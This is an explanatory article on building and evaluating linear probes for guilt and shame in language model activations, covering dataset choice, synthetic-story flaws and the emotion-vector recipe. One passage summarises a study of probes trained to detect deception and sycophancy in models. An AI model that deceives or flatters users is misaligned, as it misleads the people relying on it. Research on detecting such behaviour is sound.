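# Linear probes for guilt and shame in language model activations

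## What these probes measure, and what guilt and shame mean here

A linear probe for guilt is a small calculation that takes a language model's internal numbers as it processes a text and gives a single score for how closely they resemble the numbers that usually accompany guilt. Researchers have built similar probes for many concepts, such as truthfulness, political leaning and the sentiment of film reviews. Guilt and shame are a small and recent part of the field, and they mostly appear in studies of many emotions at once. The score is easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because a text can involve guilt in several ways, and partly because psychologists disagree about where guilt ends and shame begins.

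### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, typically thousands. Each layer computes an update from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, and adds the update to the token's numbers. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values at one token after one layer are an activation. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 6,000 activations, so anyone who builds a probe has to choose which to use. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation reflects nothing that comes after its token.

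Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, the few thousand numbers in an activation fix a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distances and angles work as usual. The idea that a concept might be a direction in such a space comes largely from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems assigned to single words. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, subtracting the list for "queen" from the list for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". If guilt worked the same way, the activations for a story about a guilty man and the same story about an untroubled man would differ by roughly the same amount in the same direction, whatever the plot. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, because any one activation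 lies more or less far along thousands of them at once, and many of them correspond to some feature of the text.

There is also a mechanical reason to expect this. Much of what a layer does is take weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out position along a direction with very little computation. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, but Lee and colleagues list counterexamples. In the activations of some models, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle. The weak form holds only that some features are directions, which is nearly impossible to refute and gives little help with any particular feature. The mathematical arguments for the hypothesis don't help much either, since the main ones cover only a model's last layer and researchers usually look for emotions in earlier layers. Success with gender or film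 reviews doesn't carry over to guilt, so the case for a guilt direction has to rest on experiments with guilt.

In one result from the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then used probes to recover the state of the board from its activations. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%. The activations encoded the board linearly, but by whose stone it was rather than by color. A guilt probe might likewise perform poorly only because the researcher has defined the boundaries of guilt incorrectly.

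### Projection, probe and AUROC

Projection turns an activation into one number. To keep the sums small, suppose that activations had three entries instead of thousands, that the guilt direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), and that the activation at some token were (2, 1, −1). Multiply entry by entry and add:

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2.0

This sum is the dot product. Because the direction has length one (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), the dot product is also the projection, so the activation extends a distance of 2.0 along the direction. Any component at right angles to the direction, such as the third entry here, doesn't change the score. Some studies report cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the activation. That length is √6, or about 2.45, so the cosine similarity is 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1.

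A linear probe uses only the activation's projection. The simplest kind sets a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the activation above counts as guilt, while a second activation of (0, 1, 4) projects to 0.8 and does not, even though it is longer. Other probes return a probability. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether a model's output will be in French, where the log-odds of French rise linearly with the projection. Suppose the guilt probe's log-odds are 2 × (projection − 1.5). The first activation then gets log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73, and the second gets −1.4, or 0.20.

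Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty text scores above a randomly chosen comparison text. Suppose two guilty texts score 3.0 and 1.2, and two comparison texts score 1.5 and 0.4. The guilty text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 1.2 against 1.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set a threshold. It also doesn't reflect how rare guilty texts are, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms in a collection with very few guilty texts.

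### Guilt, shame and their neighbours

All of this assumes that somebody can sort texts into guilty and not guilty. Most psychologists start from a distinction between guilt and shame that goes back to the American psychologist and psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis and her 1971 book *Shame and Guilt in Neurosis*. In both emotions a person judges himself badly after a failure or a wrong, but a guilty person condemns a specific act, while an ashamed person condemns his whole self. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame*, a study of children aged 8 to 13, expresses Lewis's contrast as "I did *that* wrong" for guilt and "*I* did that wrong" for shame. Guilty people also tend to apologise and try to repair the damage, while ashamed people tend to want to hide.

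The same event can lead to guilt or shame. *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects* (Semaan, 2025) describes experiments in which people read about a misfortune and then completed a sentence about how it might have gone otherwise. Those who began with "If only I hadn't" reported more guilt, and those who began with "If only I weren't" reported more shame. A story's topic is therefore a poor guide to whether a text should be labelled as guilt or shame.

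Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, dispute the mainstream view that shame is about the self and guilt is about behaviour. A person can feel guilty for being a coward, which is a judgement on the self, and can feel ashamed of one defect without condemning everything else about themselves. They argue instead that guilt concerns responsibility for harm, while shame concerns falling short of the person one would like to be, so people can be ashamed of something they didn't choose, such as a disability. They also point out that a questionnaire behind much of the evidence for the mainstream view has the self/behaviour distinction written into its items. Probe studies could easily repeat this circularity. If a researcher writes every guilt text about an act and every shame text about a self, a probe that separates the two sets may be detecting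 only that difference in subject matter.

People ordinarily use the words "guilt" and "shame" more loosely than either theory does. *The Moralizing Effect* reports that the two emotions occur together and that laypeople do not consistently distinguish the words. Language models learn from large amounts of ordinary writing, so a direction computed from the word "guilty" may well match common usage more closely than Lewis's theory.

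Regret is one of three neighbouring emotions that further complicate the labelling. Like guilt, it involves wishing one had chosen differently, but it does not depend on harm to somebody else. *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret* (Wagner, Handke and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people imagined leaving their clothes on the bathroom floor, where either they or their mother would trip and break a foot. Ratings of guilt, but not of regret, were much higher when the mother fell. In the paper's own experiment, participants chose between lotteries with real money at stake, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a sick child, and guilt was again associated with losses to the other person. Guilt has a strong tendency to involve other people, but it doesn't always. In one study that Miceli and Castelfranchi cite, breaking a diet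 was among the most common causes of guilt.

*‘Drugs That Make You Feel Bad’*, an article on remorse in criminal sentencing, describes remorse, a heavier emotion, as sorrow for the situation, compassion for the victim and self-loathing. Lewis's scheme would assign the self-loathing to shame. Embarrassment, a lighter emotion, requires a real or imagined audience, passes sooner than guilt, and comes with less sense of responsibility, according to Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) in *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*.

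Workable definitions for labelling texts use only what these accounts share. Guilt is distress over something one did or failed to do, for which one holds oneself responsible. Shame is distress over being a lesser person than one ought or would like to be. Many real texts will fit both definitions.

### Four meanings of a high reading

Most later studies of emotion in model activations follow *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026. In it, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed an "emotion vector", a direction in the activations of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, for each of 171 emotion words, including "guilty".

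A high score on such a direction could mean that the text contains guilt words, or that a character in it feels guilty. It could mean that the situation would make a person feel guilty, whether or not anyone in the text does. Or it could mean that the model is about to write as a guilty speaker would. In most guilty texts these go together. They come apart in the following invented passage:

> The court found Martin guilty of emptying his mother's savings account. He shrugged and went to lunch. His sister had known for a year and told nobody; that night she lay awake working out how much of it she could pay back. In the morning Martin's solicitor, whose mind was on his train, sat down to write to the old woman in Martin's name. "Dear Mum," he began,

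The only guilt word is in the opening sentence, where it refers to a verdict, not a feeling. Martin's situation would trouble most people, but he shrugs. His sister feels guilty by both Lewis's definition and Miceli and Castelfranchi's, but no guilt word appears near her. After "Dear Mum," the most likely continuation is an apology, so the activation at that comma may already represent guilty language, even though the solicitor feels no guilt. A single average over the passage would mix these cases together.

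Sofroniew and colleagues ran tests that bear on each of the four, though mostly with other emotions. To see whether their vectors respond to the emotion word alone, they compared statements of feeling an emotion with statements of not feeling it. Scores at the emotion word were similar for both in early layers, but by late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero. To test how the vectors handle characters, they wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions. A later mention of one person, even by a pronoun, raised the score for that person's emotion again, while the score for the other's stayed low.

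Their clearest test of whether the probes respond to the situation described uses fear. A user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and only the dose varies between prompts. At 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" score rose in later layers, although the user is cheerful and no fear word appears. To test whether the probes track the upcoming reply, they used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one expected in the answer. None of these users expresses guilt. Scores at the last token before the answer correlated at 0.87 with scores during the answer, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

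The evidence on guilt is thinner. The "guilty" vector raises the model's probability of producing the tokens "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed", so it already overlaps with shame. The team also tested twelve prompts, each written to evoke a different emotion without naming it. In the guilt prompt, a user forgot their mother's birthday, was at a party instead of calling her, and feels terrible. The matching vectors generally responded, which is evidence that they don't just detect emotion words. But the birthday prompt contains both a person who feels guilty and a situation that provokes guilt, so it can't show which of the two the vector responds to.

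Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that an emotion vector tracks the emotion relevant to the current phrase and the upcoming text. If so, the same guilt direction could give a high score for any of the four reasons, depending on the layer and token, so a guilt score reported without its layer and token is almost impossible to interpret.

None of the four meanings involves the model feeling guilty. Calling an activation "guilt-like" means only that it lies far along a direction computed from texts about guilt. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply any subjective experience, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, repeats the point. The summary also gives a reason to expect such directions in a system that only predicts text. A character consumed by guilt makes different choices from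 one who feels vindicated, so a model that represents the difference will predict the story better. This reason applies whether or not the model feels anything. Even when the model writes in the first person, the solicitor's letter shows that a writer can express guilt without feeling it.

To build and evaluate a guilt probe, a researcher first chooses texts, computes a direction from the model's activations on them, and compares the direction's scores with those of simpler baselines. The researcher then tests the direction on text written for some purpose other than the experiment. Interpretation comes last, because there is nothing about guilt to interpret if the direction does no better than a word count.

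## Choosing the labelled texts, and the faults of synthetic ones

A guilt direction reflects whatever distinguishes the texts labelled "guilt" from the comparison texts. If the guilt texts are also longer, or mention churning stomachs more often, the direction includes those differences too, and the calculation can't separate them from guilt. The choice of texts therefore matters at least as much as how the direction is calculated.

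### Where the labels come from

Most emotion vectors come from stories that a language model wrote on request. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeats the procedure of Sofroniew and colleagues on Google's model Gemma 2 27B. In this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories for every combination of 100 topics and 171 emotion words, 205,200 in all. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, include a similar prompt. The model must write about a character who feels the emotion, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. The label is the emotion word in the prompt, so it records what the model was supposed to write about.

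Other datasets collect people's own reports. For ISEAR (the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions), which dates from the 1990s, psychologists asked students in 37 countries to describe occasions when they had felt each of seven emotions, including guilt and shame. In crowd-enVENT, which Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger released in 2022, paid online workers did much the same for a longer list of emotions. Because the label comes from the person who had the feeling, it is good evidence that guilt occurred. But the writer may leave out whatever made the event feel bad, and then a reader (or a language model) has little evidence of the guilt in the text.

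EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 conversations, also starts from short descriptions that paid workers wrote for a given emotion. Its 32 categories include guilty, ashamed and embarrassed. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained probes on 400 descriptions for each of ten categories, but left out these three. Their examples show how uneven the descriptions are. One "devastated" description reads, in full, "Passing of my mother", and an "anxious" one is about somebody who drank a whole pot of coffee and feels strange.

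GoEmotions (Demszky and colleagues, 2020) contains about 58,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit, each labelled by several raters for the emotions it expresses. The raters could choose remorse or embarrassment, but not guilt or shame. They didn't know what the writers felt, and in short comments they probably often chose remorse because of the word "sorry". In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) instead used a language model to sort 300,000 Reddit comments into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Guilt isn't one of these categories, so a guilty comment has to be labelled sadness, disgust or neutral. *Guilt Detection in Text* (Meque, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that covers only guilt, built for training text classifiers.

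| Texts | Labels close to guilt or shame | Amount | Who chose the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowell's stories | guilty, ashamed, remorseful, embarrassed and others | 1,200 per label | Nobody; it is the word in the prompt |
| ISEAR | guilt, shame | about 1,100 per label | The person who had the emotion |
| crowd-enVENT | guilt, shame | 275 per label | The person who had the emotion |
| EmpatheticDialogues | guilty, ashamed, embarrassed | roughly 800 per label | The writer of the description |
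| GoEmotions | remorse, embarrassment | a few hundred per label | Outside raters |

These labels aren't interchangeable. A direction computed from ISEAR reflects how people write about events that made them feel guilty, while one computed from GoEmotions reflects how apologetic comments sound. Researchers use the synthetic stories mainly because no other source has thousands of texts for every emotion word.

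### Keyword-free vignettes, and a triple for guilt and shame

Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, objects that the texts in this research usually contain words for the emotion under study. A probe that gives "I am furious" a high score may be detecting anger, or only the word "furious". To distinguish these cases, Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 480 short vignettes. In 192 of them, the situation alone evokes an emotion. There are four of these for each combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Another 192 are their matched neutral versions, and 48 present the emotions at moderate intensity. The last 48 are vivid descriptions in which nobody has anything at stake, such as a lathe cutting brass. A probe that scores these highly is probably detecting rich description.

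The twins are the most useful part. In one rage vignette, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty, with his brother's signature on six withdrawals. In its twin, the same papers show that the fund has grown by 4% and received six automatic deposits. Both texts include the father, brother, daughter, papers and phone, and they are 82 and 81 words long.

Keeman checked the vignettes with three standard tools. The first, a lexicon of emotion words, found slightly fewer of them in the emotional vignettes than in their twins (6.0% of words against 7.1%). The second, a classifier trained on GoEmotions, rated the vignettes as more emotional than the twins (0.44 against 0.24), but it identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of them, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. The third, a lexicon of pleasant and unpleasant words, did separate the vignettes from their twins, because of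 words like "death" and "died". So emotion words can't explain a probe's success on these pairs, but other vocabulary could. For example, a classifier that only counts words could learn from the pairs to associate empty accounts with emotion. The same caution applies to Keeman's earlier set of 96 vignettes, on which probes separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly.

A bigger problem for a guilt probe is that the battery includes neither guilt nor shame. It covers the eight primary emotions of the psychologist Robert Plutchik (rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance), who treated guilt and shame as blends. The battery can therefore show whether a guilt probe gives false positives on rage or grief, but not whether it detects guilt.

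Guilt and shame would need triples instead of pairs. Here is an invented one:

> *Guilt.* Nadia had promised to collect her father from the clinic at four, but she stayed for another drink. He waited an hour, then walked home on his new hip. That night she lay still, listening to him climb the stairs one step at a time.

> *Shame.* Nadia collected her father from the clinic at four. The nurse asked her to read him the discharge form, but she had never learned to read. A ten-year-old boy took it and read it aloud. That night she heard her father on the stairs, one step at a time, and lay still.

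> *Neutral.* Nadia collected her father from the clinic at four. The nurse gave her the discharge form, and she read it to him while they waited for the lift. They were home by five. That night she heard her father on the stairs, one step at a time, and lay still.

All three versions include Nadia, her father, the clinic and the discharge form, use no emotion words, and are 50 to 52 words long. They end with the same sentence, so any difference between their activations at "lay still" must come from the earlier text. In the shame version Nadia has done nothing wrong, which fits Miceli and Castelfranchi's point that people can be ashamed of things they didn't choose.

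One triple is not enough, because its versions differ in more than the emotion. Only the guilt version contains a drink and a person in pain, and only that version lacks a nurse. Only the shame version has an audience. A full set would need some guilty characters who are seen by others and some ashamed ones who are alone. It should also include some guilt about a trait and some shame about an act, or it would build in the textbook contrast between acts and selves that it ought to test. Several people should write the texts, since Keeman names his sole authorship as a limitation. Readers who don't know the intended labels should sort the texts, because people often confuse guilt and shame, and a text may not convey the one its writer intended.

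### What is in a thousand "guilty" stories

The usual problem with model-written stories is that nobody has read them. DEJAN AI, an Australian search marketing agency, repeated the Anthropic procedure on Google's Gemma 4 31B and put individual training stories online, which makes them easy to examine. According to the project's documentation (*Gemotions*), Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model, wrote 171,000 stories, ten for each combination of topic and emotion. The "guilty" vector was computed from 1,000 of them.

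One of the 100 topics is a teenage diary that becomes public. In one "guilty" story on this topic, Leo finds his high-school crush at the supermarket with a printed copy of his diary. He mumbles an apology and flees while she laughs. In another, Clara finds her diary online, feels her face grow hot and stumbles to the restroom. Neither character has harmed anyone or believes they have. Four more "guilty" stories on the topic also contain exposure but no wrongdoing. By the working definitions above, all six depict shame or embarrassment.

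The topic is an extreme case, so a sample chosen without regard to topic is fairer. Two web searches for "guilty" stories, neither naming a topic, returned passages from 20 stories. Ten fit the working definition of guilt. In three of these, a father has looked through his daughter's account knowing that he shouldn't, a son has skipped calls and birthdays for the sake of promotions, and a man blames himself for introducing a friend to Wicca. Four others instead depict despair over a woman's deleted emails, distress at a friend's religious conversion, shock at finding one's own work copied, and dread of awkward meetings after a complaint went to the wrong person. In the remaining six, the cause of the distress is unclear. For example, a man can't look at his housemate, for no stated reason.

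This count of 10, 4 and 6 illustrates the fault but doesn't estimate how common it is, because search results aren't a random sample and a second reader could easily move three or four passages. Hollowell got a far better result when he read 300 of his stories, ten for each of 30 randomly chosen emotions. He judged that 298 depicted their label, and one of the two failures was a "perplexed" story that depicted guilt. The difference may come from the models that wrote the texts, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much stronger than Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. It may also come from the readers. Hollowell judged all the stories himself, and a reader who asks whether a story shows "guilty" will accept more than one who has to choose between guilt, shame, embarrassment and dread.

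The mismatch comes partly from the design. Every topic is paired with every emotion, so the generating model has to write a guilty story about a diary leak, and it is easiest for a weak model to write the obvious story and ignore the label. Nearly the same diary plot appears in DEJAN AI's collection under "ashamed", "humiliated", "embarrassed", "regretful" and "remorseful". The plot changes when the emotion is different enough from these. In the "compassionate" version, a woman reflects that the people who mock her are probably hurting too, and wishes them well.

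Averaging over 1,000 stories removes some of this error, because errors in different directions mostly cancel. The "guilty" vector does retain something of guilt, since DEJAN AI lists "ashamed" and a Korean word for fault or blame among the tokens that the vector makes more likely. But the errors in the diary stories all lean towards exposure, which is also what the "ashamed" stories are about. This pulls the guilt and shame vectors together, so some of their similarity in such a model may come from Gemini's writing. To catch this, readers need to see the stories without labels and choose the emotion from a list that includes similar emotions. A few hundred stories would be enough to show whether the problem affects 1% or 30% of them.

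### Words, topics and clichés

A ban on naming the emotion can still let in the names of related emotions. The Gemma replication told its generating model never to name the emotion, but a student who invented a tragedy for his college essay "felt the heavy cloak of shame", and two "remorseful" stories, about a man who abandoned a friend and a teacher who wrongly accused a student, mention guilt. Banning direct synonyms, as the van der Ben prompt does, leaves the same gap, because "shame" isn't a synonym of "guilt". Hollowell found that none of his 300 stories used its own label or an obvious variant, but that check would also miss the name of a related emotion. The sign of this fault is that a probe does well until those words are deleted. A better check is to search every story for the whole family of words (guilt, shame, remorse, regret, blame, fault, sorry, embarrassed, and so on) and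 compare how often each one occurs under each label.

Deleting words from the test set is a common version of that check. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, trained a probe on model-written responses that either help a person in distress or stick to a task. The AUROC stayed at 1.0 after he removed 41 words such as "compassion" from the test texts, about 13.5 replacements per pair. The probe therefore didn't need those words, but it may have relied on the vocabulary of tasks and objectives instead of detecting empathy. That vocabulary remained in the unfeeling responses, which came from a prompt to prioritise efficiency. Cadile found that every score was negative, though less so for empathic texts, and suggests that the probe may measure an absence of task focus. A guilt probe could likewise rely on some other difference between the guilty and neutral texts.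 For example, if the neutral texts are all calm conversations with an assistant and the guilty ones are all fiction, the probe can succeed by detecting fiction.

If the generating model is asked for stories about guilt and left to choose the topics, it will tend to write about affairs, car accidents and forgotten birthdays. A probe trained on those stories may respond to car accidents in general, which would show up as a high score for a plain news report of a crash. The crossed design addresses this by using the same topics under every label, but it introduces the diary problem. Researchers can reduce that problem by choosing topics that are compatible with guilt, shame and neither, such as the clinic in the triple above. Crossing topics with labels is harder in a small corpus. The van der Ben study has 100 topics but only nine stories per emotion, so each emotion can cover at most nine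 topics.

The clichés follow from the ban on emotion words. The model is instructed to use bodily sensations instead, and it reuses a small number of them. A throat tightens in four of the 20 passages above, and none of those four clearly depicts guilt. Whole phrases recur as well. A "guilty" woman, an "ashamed" man and a "regretful" woman all shield or protect themselves from "the digital storm". The prompt requires varied phrasing only among the stories in one reply, so thousands of separate replies can repeat one another.

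A cliché does no damage if it is equally common under every label, because subtracting the average over all emotions removes it. Clichés that are more common under some labels remain, for instance if guilty characters avoid people's eyes and frightened ones don't. Researchers can find these by counting which phrases are most over-represented under "guilty". A more direct test is to write texts that describe the sensation without the emotion. If a man with a sore throat who skips breakfast and avoids bright light gets a high guilt score, the probe has learned the cliché.

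Sofroniew and colleagues warn, in a passage Keeman quotes, that probes built from synthetic stories may lean towards stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion. This is a limitation for guilt, because much of the guilt in ordinary writing is neither stereotyped nor explicit. People show it by justifying themselves, changing the subject or offering to help with the washing-up.

### Length, style and narration

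Labels can also correlate with features unrelated to emotion. In Zhang and Zhong's collection, which combines natural comments with ones that a model rewrote or invented, the median surprise text has 12 words and the median sadness text has 27. Rewritten comments tend to be longer than natural ones because the model adds description, and rewriting supplied about half of the fear texts but only a quarter of the joy texts. A probe trained on this collection could gain some accuracy by detecting length or the rewriting model's style, without detecting emotion. The two collections of van der Ben and colleagues also differ in length, with stories averaging about 215 words from Apertus and 144 from Gemma.

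The Anthropic prompt asks for a mix of first and third person but leaves the proportions to the model, which may write more of the guilty stories in the first person because guilt suits confession. If it does, the direction will partly represent first-person writing. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), a study of twelve models with "guilty" among its 21 labels, used only third-person descriptions because earlier work had found that first-person or role-played text can shift the direction.

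The researcher can check all of these features quickly by training a classifier on only word count, average sentence length and the share of first-person pronouns. If it separates guilty from comparison texts better than chance, the texts need matching, by trimming them to equal length or dropping some until the proportions are equal.

### Splitting by topic and by generating model

Researchers normally test a probe on texts they held back from training. With synthetic stories, the usual way of choosing which ones to hold back hides most of the faults above.

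Suppose a researcher randomly puts 800 of the 1,000 "guilty" stories in the training set and tests on the other 200. Each test story has nine siblings, meaning stories written by the same model for the same topic and emotion, and on average about seven of them are in the training set. The chance that a given test story has no sibling there is less than one in a million. Siblings are often near-duplicates, so a probe that has only memorised how Gemini handles a guilty diary will still score well. Removing exact duplicates, as Zhang and Zhong did before their random 90/10 split, barely reduces this problem. It is especially serious for part of their collection, because the model wrote the invented comments by imitating real ones from the same collection.

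Cadile's split has the same weakness on a small scale. He had 50 pairs of responses from five scenarios and kept each pair together, with 35 pairs for training and 15 for testing. But with about ten pairs per scenario, the same scenarios almost certainly appeared in both sets. The probe's AUROC of 0.996 to 1.00 at the best layer of each model shows that it works on new responses to familiar scenarios, but not whether it would work on a new scenario.

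Splitting by topic addresses this. The researcher sets aside, say, 20 of the 100 topics and keeps every story on them out of training, whatever its label. The probe's score on these stories should stay about the same if it has learned guilt, and fall if it has learned plots. The size of the fall measures how much of the original result depended on plots. To look for remaining near-duplicates, one can pair each test story with the most similar training story and read the closest pairs.

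Splitting the stories by topic can't show whether a probe relies on clichés or length, because the same model wrote the training and test stories. Checking for this requires training on one model's stories and testing on another's. Cadile alternated between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo to avoid the quirks of a single model, but he mixed their stories instead of holding out one model's for testing, so his results can't show whether the probe depends on either model's quirks.

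In the van der Ben study, researchers computed emotion vectors for two models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, from each model's stories in turn, and compared the main axes of the vectors with human ratings. For valence, it made little difference which model wrote the stories, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. For arousal, which is how agitated or calm an emotion is, the correlation never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories but reached 0.41 and 0.45 with Gemma's. Both models showed the effect, so it seems to come from the stories, though what in them causes it is unknown. The result concerns all 171 emotions together, but it is a bad sign for probes meant to separate guilt from shame. Both emotions are unpleasant, so such a probe has to rely on something other than valence, the only feature these experiments show to be robust to a change of writer.

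Neither split can detect a labelling error that appears in both the training and test texts. If stories labelled "guilty" are actually about humiliation in both sets, the probe learns the wrong concept and still scores well. Only reading the stories can reveal this fault. Stories from two different models may also share clichés, because the models learned from much the same fiction, so the probe still needs to be tested on human writing. An Anthropic probe scored well on synthetic dialogues but then failed on documents.

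Work on other concepts shows that a probe's success can depend heavily on its dataset. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then tested each probe on the other datasets. Many transferred poorly. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. The probes may have learned correlations peculiar to their own data, such as a topic or a prompt format. Or "sycophancy" may cover two different behaviours, a possibility Mahadik and Skapars leave open. Datasets of guilt could divide in the same way, with apologies in one group and private self-reproach in the other.

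They addressed this by restricting the probe's input. They had the model answer questions as characters such as a spin doctor or a whistleblower, and found the three main axes along which its activations differed between characters. Then they trained new probes only on the position along those axes. Transfer between datasets improved in most cases, while accuracy on the original dataset sometimes fell. This is what one would expect if the unrestricted probes had been using shortcuts that only worked on the original dataset. Nobody has yet published the equivalent test for guilt, although a direction from synthetic stories is available, as are the guilt and shame reports in ISEAR and crowd-enVENT to test it on.

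## Computing the direction

A researcher with a set of labelled texts can compute a guilt direction using only averages and subtractions of the model's activations. The choice of what to subtract matters a great deal, because the same activations can produce guilt and shame vectors that are almost parallel or exactly opposite.

### The Anthropic recipe

Sofroniew and colleagues start with 171 emotion words, 100 topics and 12 stories for each pair of topic and emotion, which makes 1,200 stories for "guilty".

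1. Run each story through the model and average its activations at one layer, from the 50th token to the last. If h(t) is the activation at token t and the story has T tokens, the story's average is a = [h(50) + h(51) + … + h(T)] / (T − 49).
2. For each emotion e, average a over that emotion's 1,200 stories. The result is the class mean, m(e).
3. Average the 171 class means to get the grand mean, g, and subtract it: v(e) = m(e) − g.
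4. Run emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and find the principal components of their activations, p₁, p₂ and so on, until together they explain 50% of the variance. Remove each one from the emotion vector: v′(e) = v(e) − (v(e)·p₁)p₁ − (v(e)·p₂)p₂ − …
5. Score a new activation x by its projection, x·v′(e) / |v′(e)|, where |v′(e)| is the length of the vector.

The recipe skips the first 49 tokens because the emotion may not be apparent yet. In a 200-token story, that discards almost a quarter of the text. Subtracting the grand mean removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction in Claude's style. Principal components are directions ordered by how much a set of activations varies along them. The first, p₁, is the direction of greatest variation, p₂ is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to p₁, and so on. The reasoning behind step 4 is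 that a direction along which activations vary strongly when no emotion is present probably reflects something else.

Sofroniew and colleagues took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. They don't disclose how many layers the model has, and they leave some other details unspecified, which anyone repeating the work has to choose. For Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell used layer 31 of 46, produced 500 neutral dialogues with Anthropic's published prompt, and computed the neutral components separately at each layer. This gives a list of 4,608 numbers for each emotion at each layer.

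A quick way to check such a vector is to multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Claude, the "guilty" vector gives high scores to tokens like "guilt" and "conscience". In Gemma, Hollowell found that "guilt" ranked first, but the next four tokens were fragments with no clear connection to it, including the end of "soirée". When he applied Gemma's output normalisation to the vector before multiplying, "guilt" dropped out of the top five. A messy list of tokens is therefore weak evidence that a direction doesn't represent the emotion.

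### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have three entries and that there are only three emotions, with class means of (4, 2, 1) for guilt, (4, 1, 2) for shame and (1, 0, 0) for joy. Adding these and dividing by three gives a grand mean of (3, 1, 1). Subtracting it gives the emotion vectors:

guilt: (4, 2, 1) − (3, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0)

shame: (4, 1, 2) − (3, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1)

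The two vectors share a nonzero first entry, and each has one other nonzero entry where the other vector has a zero. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2.

Now suppose the neutral transcripts vary mostly along the first entry, so that the single component (1, 0, 0) explains half of their variance. The guilt vector's dot product with this component is 1, so step 4 subtracts 1 × (1, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 1, 0). The shame vector becomes (0, 0, 1). The cosine is now 0, so the cleaning has removed all the similarity between the guilt and shame vectors.

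Suppose a new text has the activation (5, 3, 1). With the raw vectors, it scores (5 + 3)/√2 = 5.66 on guilt and (5 + 1)/√2 = 4.24 on shame. With the cleaned vectors, it scores 3 and 1. These scores mean little without a reference point, such as the grand mean, which scores 2.83 on both emotions with the raw vectors and 1 on both with the cleaned ones. Relative to the grand mean, the new text scores 2.83 on guilt and 1.41 on shame with the raw vectors, and 2 and 0 with the cleaned ones. The text's relative shame score is therefore half its guilt score with the raw vectors, but no higher than the grand mean's with the cleaned ones.

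### Was the removed component noise?

Which cosine is right depends on what the first entry represents, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone. Guilt and shame both average 4 on it, and joy averages 1. If it represents unpleasantness, the cleaning has removed part of guilt itself, and the cosine of 0 leaves out a real similarity between guilt and shame. If it represents story length, and the guilty and ashamed stories just happen to be longer than the joyful ones, the raw cosine of 0.5 is misleading.

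Neutral text varies along the first entry, but this is only weak evidence that the entry is noise. Neutral conversations still differ in how pleasant they are, since one may be about a cancelled flight and another about a birthday cake. Many are also between a user and an assistant, and assistants apologise for mistakes. Removing a component that distinguishes apologies from other replies would also remove some of the guilt signal.

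The evidence so far suggests that most of what the cleaning removes is noise. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it made the scores steadier from one token to the next, and that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. Hollowell found that in Gemma it removed 18% of the vectors' variance. The correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of pleasantness rose from 0.68 to 0.72, whereas removing mostly valence should have lowered it. In a follow-up on six Gemma 2 models, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) suggests that the neutral components mostly encode word frequency, length and formatting, though he didn't measure what they contain.

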